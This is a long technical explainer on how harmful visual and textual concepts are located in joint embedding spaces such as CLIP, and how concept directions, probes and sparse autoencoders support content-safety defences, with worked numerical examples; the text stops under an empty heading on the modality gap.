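# Locating harmful concepts in joint embedding spaces, and using their location for defence

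## What a joint embedding space is and what it means to locate a concept in it

A joint embedding space is a vector space that several kinds of input share. Each kind of input has its own encoder, a neural network that turns an item such as a photograph or a sentence into a list of numbers called its embedding. Training gives matching items nearby embeddings, so a photograph of a dog is close to the words "a photo of a dog". The best-known model of this type is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Image search, image generators and chatbots that accept pictures have all used CLIP or one of its successors.

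Developers train these encoders on images and captions from the web, including violent, sexual and hateful material, and the resulting space has places for that material as it does for ordinary concepts such as dogs. Knowing these places would help a defender block, remove or monitor the content, but it would equally help someone who wants to reach it. What "place" can mean depends on how the space was formed.

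### How contrastive training builds the space

OpenAI's paper on CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes training the model on 400 million image–caption pairs. The image encoder and the text encoder each end in a linear projection to the same number of dimensions, and the model then rescales every vector to length one. All embeddings therefore lie on the surface of a sphere and differ only in direction. The usual way to compare two of them is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors of length one, this equals the dot product, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

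Training works through batches of $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. Write $f$ for the image encoder and $g$ for the text encoder. The model computes the similarity of every image with every caption in the batch, which gives $N$ true pairs and $N^2 - N$ mismatches, and adjusts both encoders to lower this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(x_i)\cdot g(y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f(x_i)\cdot g(y_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{f(x_i)\cdot g(y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f(x_j)\cdot g(y_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

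The first fraction is the model's probability of picking the right caption for image $i$. Its numerator grows with the similarity between the image and its own caption, and its denominator adds up the same quantity for all $N$ captions. The second fraction is the probability of picking the right image for a given caption. The logarithm is zero when the probability is one and falls without limit as the probability nears zero. The minus sign turns this into a penalty, and $1/2N$ averages the penalties. The denominators must include the mismatched pairs, because without them the encoders could make every true pair similar by mapping all inputs to a single point.

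The remaining symbol, $\tau$, is the temperature, a number that training adjusts along with the weights. A small temperature magnifies small differences in similarity. At $\tau = 0.01$, a caption whose cosine similarity is 0.05 higher than another's is about 148 times as probable. CLIP's batches hold 32,768 pairs, so if all similarities were equal, the loss would be $\log 32{,}768$, or about 10.4, which is roughly the loss at the start of training.

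SigLIP 2, a widely used successor from Google DeepMind, replaces this contest with a loss that takes every image–caption combination in the batch separately and trains the embeddings to classify it as a match or a mismatch (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025).

What closeness measures after such training is more specific than "meaning". Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, derive the similarity score that minimises the loss:

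$$s^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} + C$$

The ideal similarity score for an image and a caption is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance, plus a constant. Real models only approximate this, since their scores are bounded and their dimensions limited. Still, it implies that a harmful concept's location depends on which captions and images are paired on the web. A euphemism that people often use to caption explicit pictures should end up near those pictures, whatever its dictionary meaning.

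The loss also depends only on dot products between image vectors and text vectors. Gupta and colleagues point out that rotating both sets of embeddings together therefore changes neither the similarities nor the loss. This makes the individual coordinates arbitrary. There is no reason to expect a single coordinate to represent violence, so anyone who wants to locate it has to search across all coordinates at once. Gupta and colleagues also compared independently trained models, including OpenAI's CLIP and a version trained on data from the non-profit LAION. Once they subtracted the average embedding, however, a single orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) came close to carrying one space onto the other. They fitted the map on images alone, but it also aligned the text embeddings, even though images and text occupy largely separate areas within each model (the modality gap).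 A direction found in one model should therefore have a counterpart in another.

Cosine similarity can be misleading when a few high-variance directions dominate the vectors. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built 210 multimodal models from 70 vision encoders and three language models, and looked for a measurement that could predict with little compute which encoders do well. One such measurement checks whether images that are neighbours in the encoder's space have captions that are neighbours in the language model's space. Its rank correlation with performance was 0.19 on raw vectors and 0.78 after the vectors were rescaled so that those directions no longer dominated. A safety filter that puts a threshold on raw similarity may well be distorted in the same way.

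### Three ways harmful content gets through

*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi et al., 2023), an early attempt to make CLIP safer, tests the model in the three roles where harmful content matters. The first is retrieval. A search system stores an embedding for each image in a collection, embeds the user's query, and returns the images whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it, so an explicit query returns explicit images. The second is text-to-image generation. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is conditioned on the output of CLIP's text encoder, so an explicit prompt leads to an explicit picture. The third is supplying the visual input to a multimodal language model such as LLaVA, where an inappropriate image can lead to a toxic description.

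Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, note that harmless prompts also sometimes produce unsafe images because of associations in the training data. They also give the main argument for intervening at the encoder, which is that one repair there can benefit several downstream systems without modifying each one. However, Stable Diffusion and LLaVA were fitted to CLIP's original geometry, so a repair that moves harmless embeddings very far will break both systems.

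That argument is now somewhat weaker for image generation, because a defence that edits CLIP's text encoder does not protect a generator that doesn't use it. According to *i1* (2026), an open recipe for text-to-image models, early generators mostly used CLIP-style text encoders, later ones adopted the text-only model T5, and recent ones often use full language models or vision-language models. Qwen-Image uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, according to Kou, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *Think-Then-Generate*. *SeFi-Image* (2026) takes intermediate vectors from several layers of Qwen3-VL, similarly to the FLUX.2 generator. CLIP-style encoders can still help. In the experiments for *i1*, adding a modern one to a T5-type encoder raised a prompt-following score from 84.66 to 85.72, although the extra connecting parameters seemed to account for most of such gains.

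### The joint space and the activations behind it

In LLaVA, the joint space ends before the language model. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), CLIP's frozen image encoder produces embeddings for the whole image and for patches of it. A small network, the projector, maps these into the language model's hidden space, where they join the vectors for the user's words. Each layer of the language model then computes new vectors, called activations, from the mixture.

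The projector was trained on image–caption pairs so that the language model could reproduce the caption, and no contrastive loss shaped the activations. A vector that stands for violence in CLIP's space therefore has no particular meaning in the activation space, which may not even have the same number of dimensions. A defender who works with activations has to find the concept again at the chosen layer.

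The choice of space also limits what a defence can catch. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) use the term "fusion boundary" for the first layer in which image and text vectors can interact. An image encoder comes before that boundary, so it processes the image without the text. Suppose a user sends an ordinary photograph of a house and asks how to enter it unnoticed. Neither the photograph nor its embedding is harmful, so a defence at the encoder has nothing to act on, but activations beyond the boundary can reflect the combination of image and request. However, changing one language model's activations protects only that model. Monitoring is possible in both the joint space and the activations. Erasing a concept from CLIP or retraining CLIP changes the joint space, while steering a multimodal model towards refusal changes its activations.

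Some current multimodal models have no joint space to edit. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a family of open models, most of which use a frozen vision encoder. The 12-billion-parameter version instead uses a single matrix multiplication to feed image patches straight to the language model. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that early-to-middle layers of that version do the processing that an encoder would otherwise do, and that the model's output depends strongly on the activations at image positions up to layer 22, near the midpoint. In Chameleon, which turns images into discrete tokens, this dependence began to weaken between layers 8 and 11, so there is no standard depth at which to look for a concept.

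This may become more common. Brown and colleagues found that, given the same total computation, a vision encoder trained from scratch together with the language model did as well as a pretrained one. Kimi K3 is already trained this way. Models with no dedicated vision parameters still did worse on visual questions, so dedicated encoders seem likely to stay, but their vectors may not be comparable with those of captions. As of late 2026, most multimodal models still start from a pretrained encoder.

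### Joint embedding models in 2026

Joint embeddings are widely used, above all for retrieval, and the models have improved. On the COCO benchmark of everyday photographs, Tschannen and colleagues list CLIP's large model as ranking the right image first for 36.5% of captions, and their largest SigLIP 2 model for 56.1%. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.9% for Google's model of the same name, which places text, images, video and audio in one space of 3,072 dimensions. The paper classes CLIP's pair of separate encoders as an early design that poorly handles mixed inputs, such as a picture with a question about it.

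The newer design passes every type of input through one shared network. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model in which images and audio first pass through their own encoders and then enter a shared transformer, the type of network that underlies language models. The model averages the transformer's output vectors, applies a linear projection, and rescales the resulting 768-dimensional vector to length one. The joint embedding is then little more than a summary of the last activations of a network similar to a language model, so the distinction drawn above for LLaVA is much smaller here. Other open models in use include *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) and WeChat's *WeMM-Embedding* (2026), which also covers video and visual documents and lists recommendation and agentic systems among its applications.

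Their losses remain contrastive, with additions that change the geometry. Schechter Vera and colleagues add hard negatives, which are near-misses chosen for each query, to the denominator. They also include similarities among queries and among targets, to keep the two groups from drifting into separate subspaces. Another term spreads embeddings over the sphere, because embedding spaces tend to collapse into narrow cones. The open model was also trained to reproduce the embeddings of Gemini Embedding 2, a closed model, so its geometry began partly as a copy. Most of the safety research on joint spaces concerns CLIP, and whether its findings carry over to spaces shaped in this way has to be tested.

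### Direction, subspace and region

Researchers who speak of where a concept "lives" in an embedding space may have any of three things in mind.

The simplest way to locate a concept is as a direction. For example, one can subtract the embedding of a street scene from the embedding of the same scene with a fight in it. If the result points in roughly the same direction for many different scenes, the shared vector $d$ is a concept direction for fighting. A defender can then score any input by the dot product of its embedding with $d$, or subtract the part of the embedding that lies along $d$ and rescale what is left. Both operations take very little compute, and both assume that adding the concept produces the same shift in the embedding whatever else the picture contains.

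A single direction may be too simple for violence, where a drawn gun, a beating and a bloodstained floor could each shift embeddings differently. A subspace, the set of all combinations of $k$ directions, covers this case, and a defender can measure or remove it as a whole. Removing each dimension also removes any harmless content that varied along it, so the loss grows with $k$. Twenty dimensions are under 3% of a full-length EmbeddingGemma 2 vector, but nearly a sixth of the 128-dimensional version that the model offers for small devices.

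A region is a bounded part of the sphere. If an embedding falls inside it, the defender can block the input, log it, or move the embedding to a safer part of the space. The simplest region is a cap, which contains all embeddings $z$ with $z \cdot c \geq t$ for some centre $c$ and threshold $t$. A monitor that flags high scores along a unit-length direction $d$ therefore flags a cap centred on $d$, so in this case using a direction is equivalent to using a region. The two differ when harmful content occupies several scattered patches, which a set of regions can cover but a single direction cannot. However, a region alone does not show which way the harmless version of an input lies.

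The literature switches between these senses. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi and colleagues describe training that disconnects harmful inputs from "unsafe regions". They also read earlier work on CLIP's compositional structure as a hint of "a distinctive path from safe to NSFW [not safe for work] zones", which is closer to a direction.

### What counts as harmful

Each of these searches starts from examples that researchers have sorted into harmful and harmless, generally using a list of categories. For ViSU, the dataset behind *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi and colleagues adopted twenty categories from Schramowski and colleagues. Ten concern hurt of some kind (violence, brutality, cruelty, abuse, harassment, humiliation, hate, suicide, suffering and harm). Five concern crime (theft, vandalism, weapons, drug use and illegal activity), and five concern sex and the body (nudity, sexual content, obscene gestures,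 blood and bodily fluids).

These categories differ in kind. Blood and weapons are visible in an image, but whether an image shows theft depends on who owns the object, and whether it shows illegal activity depends on the country. Several categories overlap heavily, and one is simply "harm". A single direction might represent nudity fairly cleanly, while a direction for illegal activity would have to cover scenes with nothing visible in common. A caption's category also doesn't determine whether the image it yields is harmful. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi and colleagues) mentions a caption about fraud that yields a picture of an ordinary office, and a benign caption about an operating room that yields disturbing surgical images.

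They say that a closed definition of safety is infeasible and call their categories "concept proxies". Their own list has 28 entries, twenty of them from an older list. To find the other eight, they used CLIP to embed the twenty old categories and 578 harmful concepts from another dataset, grouped the concepts into 30 clusters, and kept the eight clusters farthest from the old categories. They named these with help from ChatGPT. The new categories therefore depend partly on CLIP's own geometry, which matters for anyone who uses the list to study CLIP. One of the new labels is "mental health issues", and a defence that pushed away everything under that label could also make material meant for people who need help harder to find.

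Companies categorize harmful content differently from ViSU. Google's policy in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* has five headings: child sexual abuse material and exploitation, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech, and harassment. The policy covers what a model generates, whereas ViSU's list covers what a picture or sentence contains. Google's policy has no separate headings for blood, weapons or theft, and ViSU's twenty categories have no separate entry for the sexual exploitation of children.

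## How the direction of a concept is found

Researchers mainly use four methods to find a concept direction. They subtract the embeddings of matched captions, subtract the average embeddings of two groups, train a linear classifier, or train a sparse autoencoder. All four methods start from a frozen encoder's embeddings of a collection of inputs. The methods need different data and can give different directions for the same concept.

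### The difference between matched captions

The most direct method is the subtraction already described, applied to pairs of captions that differ only in the harmful concept. With $n$ such pairs $(y_k, y'_k)$, harmless version first, and a text encoder $g$, the concept direction is the average difference, rescaled to length one:

$$\Delta_k = g(y'_k) - g(y_k), \qquad d = \frac{\sum_k \Delta_k}{\left\|\sum_k \Delta_k\right\|}$$

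Averaging over many pairs cancels whatever is peculiar to a single pair.

In a three-dimensional example, caption A describes a street and caption B a kitchen, with embeddings $A=(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $B=(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Adding a fight to each caption gives $A'=(0.64, 0.48, 0.6)$ and $B'=(0.48, 0.64, 0.6)$. All four vectors have length one. The differences $A'-A=(-0.16, -0.12, 0.6)$ and $B'-B=(-0.12, -0.16, 0.6)$ point in almost the same direction (their cosine similarity is 0.996). Their average is $(-0.14, -0.14, 0.6)$, and rescaling it to length one gives $d \approx (-0.22, -0.22, 0.95)$. The dot product with $d$ is about −0.31 for both safe captions and about 0.32 for both harmful ones, so a threshold at zero separates them. The erasure methods discussed later remove the part of each vector that lies along $d$.

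The first two numbers in $d$ are negative, even though the scene is still a street, because the embeddings are rescaled to length one. With 0.6 in the third coordinate for the fight, the scene's part of the vector has a length of only 0.8. The direction therefore includes a small decrease in the scene's coordinates as well as the increase for the fight.

The method needs pairs that differ only in the concept. If the harmful captions were also longer or cruder in style, the direction $d$ would partly represent length or style. Such pairs take a lot of work to produce. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) introduces a set of 1,000 closely aligned safe and unsafe pairs, built from an existing captioning dataset.

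The embedding of a concept's name can serve as its direction, which avoids the need for pairs. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) scores an image by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a word or sentence for the unwanted concept, so users can ban anything they can name. However, a name's embedding also contains whatever short texts have in common, which subtracting paired embeddings would have removed. The scores in that work were never negative, so zero is not a natural threshold and another has to be chosen.

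### Why the differences should agree

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, give a reason to expect a fight to cause about the same shift in every scene. They consider captions made up of interchangeable parts, such as a scene and an event, and call a set of embeddings decomposable if each is a sum of one vector per part:

$$u_z = u_0 + u_{z_1} + \dots + u_{z_k}$$

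Here $u_0$ is the average of the whole set, and $u_{z_i}$ is the contribution of part $i$, which is the average of all embeddings that contain the part, minus $u_0$. This decomposition holds exactly when the difference between two embeddings does not depend on the parts they share, which is what the matched-caption method assumes. Trager and colleagues call the part vectors "ideal words" because they usually aren't embeddings of real words.

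In the example, $u_0$ is $(0.63, 0.63, 0.3)$. The ideal word for the street is $(0.09, -0.09, 0)$ and the one for the fight is $(-0.07, -0.07, 0.3)$. Adding the three gives $(0.65, 0.47, 0.6)$, which is very close to the true embedding of $A'$. The ideal word for "no fight" is the negative of the one for the fight, so the shift from "no fight" to the fight is $(-0.14, -0.14, 0.6)$, the same vector as before.

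Training should produce such sums because of the form of the contrastive loss. A model like CLIP treats the dot product of a caption vector $u_x$ and an image vector $v_y$ as a log-probability, up to a constant: $\log p(x,y) = u_x \cdot v_y + c$. Suppose that, once the image is known, the scene mentioned in a caption gives no further information about whether the caption mentions a fight. The probability is then a product of one factor for the scene, one for the event and one for the image alone. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the dot product must split into a sum for every image. If the image vectors span the whole space, the caption vector must itself be the sum of a scene vector and an event vector. Trager and colleagues also prove the converse, so in their setting embeddings are decomposable exactly when this kind of independence holds.

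The assumption often fails in real language. The paper gives the example of "green house", where the second word changes the meaning of the first. "Shooting" is a similar case for a safety filter, since it means different things before "a film", "a basketball" and "a man". The paper also proves a weaker result under a weaker assumption. If the most likely scene for an image is the same whichever event the caption mentions, and the most likely event is the same whichever scene it mentions, replacing the true embeddings with their additive approximations doesn't change the model's best guess.

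Their experiments with CLIP suggest that the approximation is usable. On MIT-States, a dataset of objects in various states, replacing 28,175 full captions with 360 ideal words raised accuracy at naming both object and state from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a dataset of shoes, using ideal words lowered accuracy from 12.4% to 10.8%. On both datasets, ideal words did better than the embeddings of the separate words (10.0% and 8.4%). All of these accuracies are low, but the comparison with separate words is a reason to prefer an average over many contexts to the embedding of a concept's name.

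In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider embeddings on which linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts also work on all the others, with the same confidence whichever valid training set was used. For concepts with two values and standard training, they prove that such embeddings must be sums of one vector per concept, and that the shifts produced by changing different concepts must be at right angles to each other. A model that handles unfamiliar combinations this well would therefore have a single direction for each concept.

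Embeddings in current models are only partly additive. Across the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, sums of concept vectors explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the embeddings, against 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Uselis and colleagues had already discarded information unrelated to the concepts in their datasets, so much of the concept-related variation was not additive. Models whose embeddings were closer to additive also did better on unseen combinations of concepts. The test images showed subjects such as rendered animals and simple shapes, where a concept such as colour is much better defined than "harm".

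### The difference of class means

Where matched pairs don't exist, one can collect a set $H$ of harmful inputs and a set $S$ of safe ones and subtract the averages:

$$d \propto \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{z \in H} z - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z \in S} z$$

If the two sets consist of complete pairs, this method gives the same direction as before, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. In the example, $(0.56, 0.56, 0.6)$ minus $(0.7, 0.7, 0)$ is again $(-0.14, -0.14, 0.6)$. But this method also works with two labelled sets of unpaired images, which is useful because nobody can photograph the same street with and without a fight and keep everything else fixed.

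The method assumes that the two sets are alike, on average, in everything except the concept. Suppose the only safe example is the street, $A$, and the only harmful one is the fight in the kitchen, $B'$. The unit difference is then about $(-0.47, 0.06, 0.88)$. It still separates the harmful captions from the harmless ones, but the harmless kitchen now scores −0.23 and the harmless street −0.34, because part of the direction represents kitchens. This confusion is harder to spot in real data, where, for example, explicit images from one set of websites and family photographs from another will differ in lighting, resolution and style as well as content.

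Balancing the groups helps reduce unwanted associations. Trager and colleagues classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where CLIP's accuracy depends on the person's gender. They embedded each hair-colour prompt once with each gender and averaged the embeddings. The gap between average accuracy and accuracy on the lowest-scoring group fell from 14.9 to 1.6 percentage points. In a similar test with birds and backgrounds, the gap fell from 39.1 to 23.3 points, so averaging does not always remove the unwanted association.

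Pairs are still useful for checking how far a direction can be trusted. In *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026), the team match each image without a concept to one with it, choosing the matches that make the total distance between partners as small as possible. This assumes that images with nearby embeddings are alike in other respects. The matching has no effect on the average difference, which is the same for any one-to-one matching, but it does affect the individual differences $\Delta_k$. The team then calculate

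$$\mathrm{DC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos\left(\Delta_k, \hat{v}_{-k}\right)$$

where $\hat{v}_{-k}$ is the average of all the differences except the $k$-th. Leaving out the pair under test prevents it from agreeing with itself. This measure, direction consistency, is 1 if every pair shifts in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if there is no common direction.

The two pairs of captions in the worked example score 0.996, but real images score much lower. For the change from clean to dirty, Sonthalia and colleagues report scores for CLIP between 0.35 (carpets and pools) and 0.62 (rooms), even when all the images show the same type of object or place. In real images, such a direction is a tendency, and individual images can depart from it a good deal.

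### A trained linear probe

A linear probe uses the same labelled sets but asks a different question, namely which flat boundary best separates harmful embeddings from safe ones. A common form is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the predicted probabilities fit the labels, while the encoder stays frozen. The vector $w$, rescaled to length one, is the probe's direction. The only assumption about the space is that a flat boundary separates the classes well enough.

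In the worked example, the probe with the widest possible margin has the same direction as the mean difference, because the two scenes differ only at right angles to it. But the two directions usually differ, and Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show why in *Navigating Neural Space*. A probe gains accuracy by cancelling anything that makes the classes harder to separate, even if it has nothing to do with the concept.

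For instance, suppose a concept shifts embeddings by $(1, 0)$, and lighting scatters them along the diagonal $(1, 1)$, with a variance of 1 along the diagonal and 0.1 across it. If both groups are bell-shaped, the best linear classifier has weights $w$ proportional to $(5.5, -4.5)$. The second weight offsets the lighting, which makes the classifier more accurate but turns $w$ 39 degrees away from the shift that the concept causes. Pushing embeddings along $w$ to add or remove the concept would therefore also move them in a direction unrelated to it.

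Pahde and colleagues recommend the vector that best predicts the activations from the labels, whereas a probe predicts the labels from the activations. With two classes, their vector reduces to the difference of class means. They tested both methods in image classifiers, not joint embedding models, using data in which they had planted the concept, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. This let them measure the true shift in activations by comparing the same image with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true shift, while the probe separated the classes better. This suggests using a probe to detect harmful content and a difference of means to change an embedding.

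Where the probe is attached also matters. *AEIOU* (2024), a defence for image generators, looks for harmful prompts in the attention heads of CLIP's text encoder, the parallel units in each layer that pass information between words. The paper argues that once CLIP has merged the prompt into one embedding, the harmful part can be mixed with a mostly benign context, so two sentences about similar objects may end up close together even though only one is harmful.

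#### Why separability is weaker than a consistent direction

High accuracy alone is weak evidence about the geometry. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can split almost any 769 points into any two groups, so a probe can fit random labels perfectly if the training set is small. High accuracy on new examples rules this out, but it doesn't show that the concept causes a consistent shift in the embeddings.

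Sonthalia and colleagues distinguish three properties of a concept. It is linearly separable if a flat boundary divides inputs that have it from inputs that don't. It has a consistent direction if the differences between matched inputs are all multiples of a single vector. It is additive if those differences are also the same length, as in Trager and colleagues' definition.

A probe can separate harmful captions from safe ones even if the harmful concept doesn't shift every embedding in the same direction. For example, if we ignore unit length, a fight might shift the street's embedding by $(1, 5)$ and the kitchen's by $(1, -5)$. If both safe captions have a first coordinate of 0, both harmful ones have a first coordinate of 1, and a probe that uses only this coordinate classifies all four correctly. But the two shifts are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.92. Their average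 is $(1, 0)$, and adding it to the street's embedding would produce a vector that the probe classifies as harmful but that is far from the embedding of a street with a fight. A monitor would therefore work here, but editing the concept with the average shift would miss most of its effect on the embeddings.

### A sparse autoencoder

The methods so far look for a concept that someone has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and describes every embedding as a sum of a few of them. In the notation of Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, an input vector $v$ goes through two steps:

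$$z = \sigma\left(E(v-b)\right), \qquad \hat{v} = Dz + b$$

The encoder matrix $E$ and the function $\sigma$ turn $v$ into a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $D$ is that feature's direction. The decoder adds up the active columns to rebuild the vector. Training minimises

$$\|v-\hat{v}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

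where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second penalises activity in $z$. Some versions drop the second term and simply keep the $k$ largest entries. The data can be any large collection of embeddings. The main assumption is that each input contains only a few of the many concepts in the world, so that the most economical description uses one direction per concept. Afterwards a person or another model still has to inspect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and work out what it stands for.

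If one ignores $b$, the street, the kitchen and $(0, 0, 1)$ are enough directions for the worked example. The fight in the street is then 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the third. The feature for the fight lies 18 degrees from the mean difference, because it doesn't include the displaced scene. However, a dictionary with four entries could have one for each caption. It would rebuild all four vectors perfectly with less total activity, so its loss would be lower, but it would have no feature for fights in general. Whether harm gets its own direction therefore depends on the size of the dictionary and the number of different scenes in the data.

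#### Four embedding spaces compared

The broadest application to joint spaces is by Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. They passed COCO's everyday photographs and captions through CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 to get 600,000 embeddings for training. They compared five ways of learning a dictionary on $R^2$, the share of the variation in the embeddings that the rebuilt vectors capture, and $L_0$, the number of active features per input. At equal sparsity, the autoencoders rebuilt the embeddings better than an older matrix-factorisation method. BatchTopK was the best autoencoder by a small margin. It applies the limit on active features to a whole batch, so complicated inputs can use more features than simple ones.

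*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists results that give an idea of what is lost through sparsity. The results are for activations in the early layers of a small CLIP image encoder, not for joint embeddings.

| Layer | Active features per vector | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| First | 57 | 89.2% |
| First | 598 | 98.7% |
| Second | 250 | 81.7% |
| Second | 1,479 | 98.4% |

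In the first layer, explaining most of the last tenth of the variance took about ten times as many active features. The sparser description omits whatever was in that tenth.

A dictionary would be of little use if every training run produced a different one. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders with 4,096 features each on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the random starting point. They then matched the directions from different runs one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. The average was only 0.16 across all features, but 0.92 among the 512 with the highest average activation, which accounted for about 99% of all activity. The most active features also stayed much the same when the team varied the ratio of images to captions from 5:1 to 1:5.

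This is less reassuring for safety than for interpretability in general. The stable features represented common things such as "red" or "two women", while the unstable ones included coherent but rare concepts such as yaks. Violence and nudity are rare in COCO, so their features would probably be unstable too. A defender would do better to train on data with many harmful examples and check that the feature reappears when training is repeated from a different random start.

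Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that almost all of the activity belonged to features that respond only to images or only to text, yet many of the directions were nearly useless for telling images from text. They explain this by the cut-off in $\sigma$. If images tend to score slightly higher than captions on some direction, the cut-off leaves the feature active for images but sets it to zero for captions. A feature's direction may therefore contain information about a caption even when the feature is zero, and a plain dot product would recover this information.

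The cut-off may not be the whole explanation. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that images and text often have different directions for the same concept, and that an autoencoder with enough features then minimises its error by giving each direction its own feature. Two other projects change the training so that images and text share features. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) adds a loss that encourages matching images and texts to use the same features. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, use no separate autoencoder and train CLIP itself with 55,296 non-negative dimensions, of which under 1% are active for a typical input. Most of the dimensions respond to both images and text. Average accuracy on standard image classification was slightly higher than for an ordinary model (75.6%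 against 75.1%), but the share of captions for which the correct image ranked first fell from 45.5% to 43.7%. This method requires the resources to train CLIP from scratch.

A large dictionary may also lack the concept one wants. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on activations from a late layer of CLIP's image encoder. It covered 96% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 28% of 20,000 common English words. Full coverage of the common words was unlikely because many have no visual meaning, but the autoencoder also missed 27% to 45% of the concepts on two lists derived from ImageNet, the dataset it was trained on. A labelled set of harmful examples always gives a direction for the concept, though that direction may be a poor one.

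One can also search for a concept's direction without any inputs. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) breaks CLIP's weight matrices into singular vectors, the directions along which a matrix acts independently, and has a language model rate how closely each one relates to seven categories of unsafe content. No one has to collect or look at harmful images, but the result depends on the language model's judgement of what each vector means.

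### Whether the model uses the concept

Even a consistent direction shows only that information is present in a vector, and the model may not use it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) describes probes trained on CLIP embeddings to name the colour of a given object in simple scenes, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. The probes were right 96% of the time from image embeddings and 100% from text embeddings, compared with 12% for guessing. But when CLIP chose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, using cosine similarity, it was right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

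Both embeddings contained the information, but the comparison between them hardly used it. A simple linear transformation of the text embeddings made much of it available. A safety filter based on similarity to captions may therefore confuse "a soldier with a rifle and a child with a toy" with "a soldier with a toy and a child with a rifle", even though a probe on the same embedding could tell them apart.

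Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise which colours were present without linking them to objects. Probes for that link still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Since a probe can score 85% on an encoder that was never taught the skill, comparing its score only with the 12% guessing rate can make the result look more impressive than it is.

Multimodal language models similarly fail to use some of the information in their encoders when they answer. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tests whether these models can judge the slant and curvature of textured surfaces. Probes found the relevant information in the image-processing parts of four models, including LLaVA and PaliGemma, and the models' failure to use it seemed to arise where they connect vision to language. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) proposes that these models use visual detail much better when they can attach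 a word to it. If so, a model might make little use of a harmful detail that has no common name, even though a probe could detect it.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether activating a sparse feature pushed LLaVA's answers towards the concept assigned to it. By their counts, about 49% of the features with above-average interpretability were also above average at steering the answers, compared with 41% of the rest. A feature's interpretability was therefore only weak evidence that it could control the output. To find out whether a model uses a concept, one has to change the vector and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

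## Whether a direction holds across kinds of image and between image and text

A defender often learns a direction from one kind of data and uses it on another. Captions about violence are easier to obtain than violent photographs, so a direction learned from text may have to work on images. The defender will also have to apply directions learned from photographs to cartoons and AI-generated pictures, and a company that replaces its encoder would like to keep using its existing directions.

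### The gap between images and text

Between text and images, the main obstacle is the modality gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

For 5,000 COCO photographs and their captions, the length of $\Delta$ in CLIP was 0.82, out of a maximum of 2. Models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences had similar gaps.

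Because of the gap between image and text embeddings, a COCO photograph is on average less similar to its own caption than to an unrelated COCO photograph. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) reports an average distance of 1.18 between a COCO image and its caption, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.30. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings* (Restrepo, Martins and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of CLIP's average image embedding on COCO photographs as 0.691, and the square of this number, 0.48, is the average cosine similarity of two images. For chest X-rays the same calculation gives 0.94. A similarity threshold that works for comparing images with images is therefore useless for comparing images with text, and it may not work for a different type of image.

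#### Where the gap comes from

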